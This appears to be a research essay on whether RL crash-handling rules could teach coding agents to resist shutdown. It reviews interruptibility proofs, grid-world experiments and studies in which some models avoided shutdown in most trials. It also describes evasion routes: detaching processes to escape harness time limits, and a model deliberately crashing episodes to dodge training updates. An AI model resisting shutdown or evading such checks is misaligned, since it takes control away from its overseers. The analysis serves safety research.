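The crash rate over the course of training matters most for the central question, because a single average can't show whether agents are learning to avoid crashes or to cause them. Anthropic's card already uses a suitable format to show how often models reason about a grader that their prompt hasn't mentioned. It divides the training run into sixths and plots a rate for each, separating long episodes from short ones because episode lengths changed during the run. A crash chart would need the same separation, since the host has more time to fail during a long rollout.

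The chart should also track the same set of tasks throughout. If a team adds tasks that use more memory halfway through, the crash rate will rise even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. This approach is practical, since Anthropic used a fixed set of environments in one comparison of how often different models misused credentials.

A sample of 10,000 rollouts from each sixth of training would be enough to detect a rise in the crash rate from 2% to 3%, since the standard error at 2% is about 0.14 percentage points if crashes are independent. Crashes caused by outages aren't independent, so the chart should show known host failures on a separate line.

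Finally, the company could report the success rate with and without crashed rollouts, since a widening gap between the two is a warning sign. Neither number would reveal the model's size, data or training algorithm.

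## Whether crash handling could teach self-protection

Scoring crashes as failures trains an agent to keep its sandbox running. Some of that training might carry over to situations in which a person wants to stop the agent, so a rule meant to produce careful agents could also produce ones that resist shutdown. The argument has four premises:

1. From the agent's side, a crash resembles an interruption, since both end the work before it is done.
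2. The agent's actions change how likely a crash is.
3. A crash costs the agent reward.
4. The avoidance it learns generalises from crashes to deliberate shutdown.

Two opposing arguments about crash handling both have serious gaps. The first is that scoring crashed rollouts as failures could teach an agent to protect itself from interruption. The second is that discarding those rollouts is an easy remedy that makes the agent indifferent to interruption, because the agent can't learn to avoid a crash from a rollout that is left out of training.

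### Endings the agent never observes

The trainer may not distinguish a crash from a shutdown request, but the agent reads the request as text and can answer it. When a container crashes, the model receives no message and writes nothing more. An agent may therefore finish training without having observed any of the crashes that shaped its behaviour.

The agent can still learn to avoid crashes, because the update acts on the commands before the crash whether or not the agent saw the result. Similarly, Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a learning algorithm can adapt to a supervisor overriding an agent's actions without observing the overrides directly. But the agent learns only narrow habits, such as running fewer processes at once or capping its output. Nothing in the rollout describes the ending, so the agent could become very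 careful about memory without learning anything about being stopped.

The resemblance is closer when the agent can see that its rollout is about to end. After every turn, Song and colleagues' environment reports how many steps remain. The agent does better if it submits before they run out, so it learns to get something done first. An operator's warning that the token budget is nearly gone would look much the same.

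### Competence and self-protection

General Reasoning found in its audits of Avalon-M1 that agents can influence their own survival. The objection is that methods for avoiding crashes don't transfer to avoiding shutdown. Running a smaller test suite, for example, makes a crash less likely but doesn't affect whether an operator stops the agent. Avoiding memory exhaustion is ordinary competence that users would want from any programmer.

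Time limits may be an exception. If a harness kills commands after 300 seconds, an agent might avoid the limit by detaching a process from the shell so that the harness no longer finds it. If the rollout then passes its tests, training reinforces a trick that could also keep a process running after an operator tries to stop it. Rules for handling crashes don't prevent this, because the rollout doesn't crash and gets its normal reward.

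If crashes score 0, the penalty is also not specific to crashes, because a wrong patch gets the same score. A correct patch gets the same reward whether the agent submits it after three commands or three hours, so the agent is rewarded for finishing the task and gets no bonus for lasting longer. A lower score for crashes, such as −0.2, comes closer to rewarding survival itself, because an agent with no chance of success then scores higher by keeping its sandbox alive than by losing it. A team that worries about self-protection therefore has a reason to score crashes the agent causes like any other failure.

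Penalizing deliberate stops would teach self-protection more directly than penalizing crashes. Such stops do happen in training. RollArt stops surplus rollouts, but these never reach the learner, so the agent isn't penalized for being stopped. If a trainer scored them as 0 instead, agents would learn to finish faster, and an agent that could hide from the scheduler would have a reason to do so.

### From crashes to shutdown requests

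The argument depends most on the step from crashes to shutdown. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a formal reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown in new situations. They consider an agent that has learned a goal which earns full reward in training. The agent now faces a new state in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to more new states.

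Training doesn't determine the rewards of these new states, so many goals fit the training equally well. Any goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. With $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour carrying on, or 90% when there are nine such states.

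This result gives little support to the argument about crashes, because the fraction would be just as high for an agent whose crashed rollouts were discarded. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also rejects the assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. In Thorstad's example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake, because models learn to respond to the relevant features of a situation.

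If Thorstad is right, generalisation depends on the features that crashes and shutdowns share. An urgent, well-justified shutdown request has little in common with running out of memory, so caution learned about memory should not extend to such requests. But a step limit and a shutdown request can both arrive when the agent has unfinished work and little time left, and an agent could have learned to respond to that situation.

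Training can also generalise in ways that people fail to predict from the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but give a model an unrelated behaviour. The search found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples of the data predicted the behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Avoiding crashes seems unrelated to resisting shutdown, but that is only weak evidence that training a model to do the first won't lead it to do the second.

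But Ye and colleagues were looking for data with these effects, and a dataset could qualify by increasing the behaviour only modestly. Each model also learned by imitating about 150 examples, not from rewards. The collection is evidence that ordinary-looking training can produce shutdown resistance, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens by accident.

### Whether discarding makes an agent indifferent

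*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and an operator then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Suppose each rollout is one job. If a shutdown scores 0, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. If the trainer discards the interrupted rollouts, carrying boxes earns 1, and the robot learns to carry boxes, as its owners wanted.

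Discarding works here because the rain is unrelated to how well the robot was doing. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias, and *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example. Ignoring discounting, one action is worth 1/2. Another leads either to a reward of 2/3 or to something worse, and is worth 1/3 on average. Suppose the agent is interrupted whenever the worse outcome occurs, and the trainer deletes those episodes. Only the good outcome remains in the data, so the second action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent switches to it and is interrupted more often.

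This is the same bias that made the risky method look better in the two-method example. Human supervision probably resembles that example more than rain, because operators usually stop an agent when something is going wrong. Suppose an operator stops agents that start deleting a user's files. If the trainer discards those rollouts, the agent has no reason to resist being stopped, but the update also never discourages the deletion, and rollouts in which nobody noticed it still get their reward.

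Making an agent truly indifferent to interruption would require a different rule. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises Orseau and Armstrong's idea roughly as having the learner update after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. Discarding an interrupted rollout in effect gives it the average reward of the rollouts that are kept, so the agent has an incentive to be interrupted when its rollout is going badly and to avoid interruption when it is going well. Accurate value estimates, of the kind Pardo and colleagues use at time limits, would remove both incentives.

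### What the proofs establish

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a period when the agent follows a policy the operator chose. They prove that Q-learning, a classic learning method, is safely interruptible, but that Sarsa, a similar method, is not.

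Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one available, while Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, which the operator may have imposed.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, one path gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator may take over, while another gives 0.9 per step and avoids that state. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If the operator takes over at least half the time, the first path is worth less than 1.75 in total and the second is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to take the path with the lower reward per step, where nobody interrupts it. The remedy is to update with an action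 drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to any case where the action taken may differ from the one the agent chose. They prove that Q-learning and a corrected Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, converge on the best policy for a world without interruptions. A learner that maximises the reward it receives finds the best policy for the world with interruptions, which can include evading them. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa, accounts for future interruptions but not for one that affects its current action, and it may not converge on any policy.

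One of their experiments used evolution strategies, a method that varies the policy at random and favours the variants that earn more. A supervisor simulated the agent's policy and blocked it in the real task if it exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. In all 100 runs, the agent learned to do the simulated task honestly and exploit the flaw in the real one.

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which earns a small reward but makes its later moves likely to be random.

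| Learning algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as a designer would want in both the whisky and off-switch worlds. The learners that left the off switch alone also ignored the damage they did to themselves by drinking the whisky. For a coding agent, filling its own memory is like drinking the whisky, and being stopped by an operator is like the off switch, so a trainer that treats every early ending the same way will handle one of these cases wrongly. Langlois and Everitt point out that a learner can behave well in both worlds if its designer chooses which interventions to treat as part of the environment. To make that choice for crashes, the designer again needs to know what caused them.

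### Whether the proofs apply to language models

The guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa don't apply to language models trained with GRPO. The proofs require a finite table of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A language model has no such table, and it rarely sees the same long conversation twice. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false once a container is dead.

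These guarantees also don't cover learners like GRPO. It follows the gradient of expected reward over whole rollouts, so if crashes score 0, it behaves like the reward-maximising learners that adapt to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO adds a value function, but that function normally predicts the reward the current policy gets, as Sarsa's table does.

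Crashes also differ from the interruptions in both papers. Those interruptions replace the agent's action with another one. In a crash, the agent's own command runs and the rollout ends. If the trainer records this as an ordinary ending with a reward of 0, the crash becomes part of the task, and even Q-learning would learn to avoid it.

Discarding interrupted rollouts doesn't give GRPO the missing guarantee. For any given way of working, the mean reward of the remaining rollouts matches what it would be without interruptions only if the interruptions happen regardless of how the rollout is going, as the rain does in the warehouse example.

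### Evidence linking training to shutdown avoidance

No published experiment appears to have varied how a trainer treats crashed or interrupted rollouts and then measured whether the resulting language model resists shutdown. The closest results come from grid worlds. In Langlois and Everitt's off-switch test, agents faced the same interruptions, and whether they disabled the switch depended on their learning algorithm.

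Thorstad describes another experiment, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), in which agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Standard training often produces agents that press the button to collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues instead used a reward designed to remove any preference between shorter and longer games. Their agents learned to choose the length nearly at random and to collect close to the maximum number of coins for that length.

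So the way training treats endings can affect whether an agent tries to prolong its run. But both experiments trained agents on the same choice they measured, so neither tests whether avoiding accidental crashes spreads to resisting shutdown. Thorstad also objects that neutrality about length sacrifices performance, because longer runs often achieve more. For a coding agent, the loss would be severe if crashes counted as endings, because a perfectly neutral agent would crash half the time when its only choices were to crash early or to finish.

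Studies of finished language models suggest more ordinary causes of shutdown resistance. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4, whose rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down. Such changes to the instructions would probably not remove a strong general aversion to ending.

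*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to requests to stop in the middle of coding work, which is closer to what agents do in training. Across seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench, although the models could check that the request came from an authorised operator. In many of the non-compliant responses, the models gave no reason. When they gave one, the most common were that the request seemed suspicious, that the task came first and that the work was nearly finished.

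In these tests, models were most likely to comply when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not merge the agent's changes. An agent with a general aversion to ending should resist this request as much as any other, but an agent trained to finish tasks would have less reason to resist once the task was cancelled. This suggests that much of the resistance comes from attachment to the task rather than a drive to keep running.

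The budget warning is the best hint that early endings in training matter. It told the agent that it had used 95% of its tokens and must stop, and it produced the most non-compliance of any message on SWE-bench. In separate runs without the signature check, it had the highest non-compliance rate on both benchmarks, at 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry, writing that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

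We would expect this from an agent if running out of budget was scored as a failure during its training. But a model could also learn from ordinary human writing to treat a budget warning as a deadline. Biyani and colleagues compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of crash handling. To test that effect directly, researchers could train copies of one agent under different crash rules and give each copy the same shutdown requests.

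Discarding crashed rollouts carries a further risk if models reason about their own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally does so without prompting. If the trainer discards crashes, such a model might crash an episode deliberately to preserve its current behaviour, since the episode would then produce no update.
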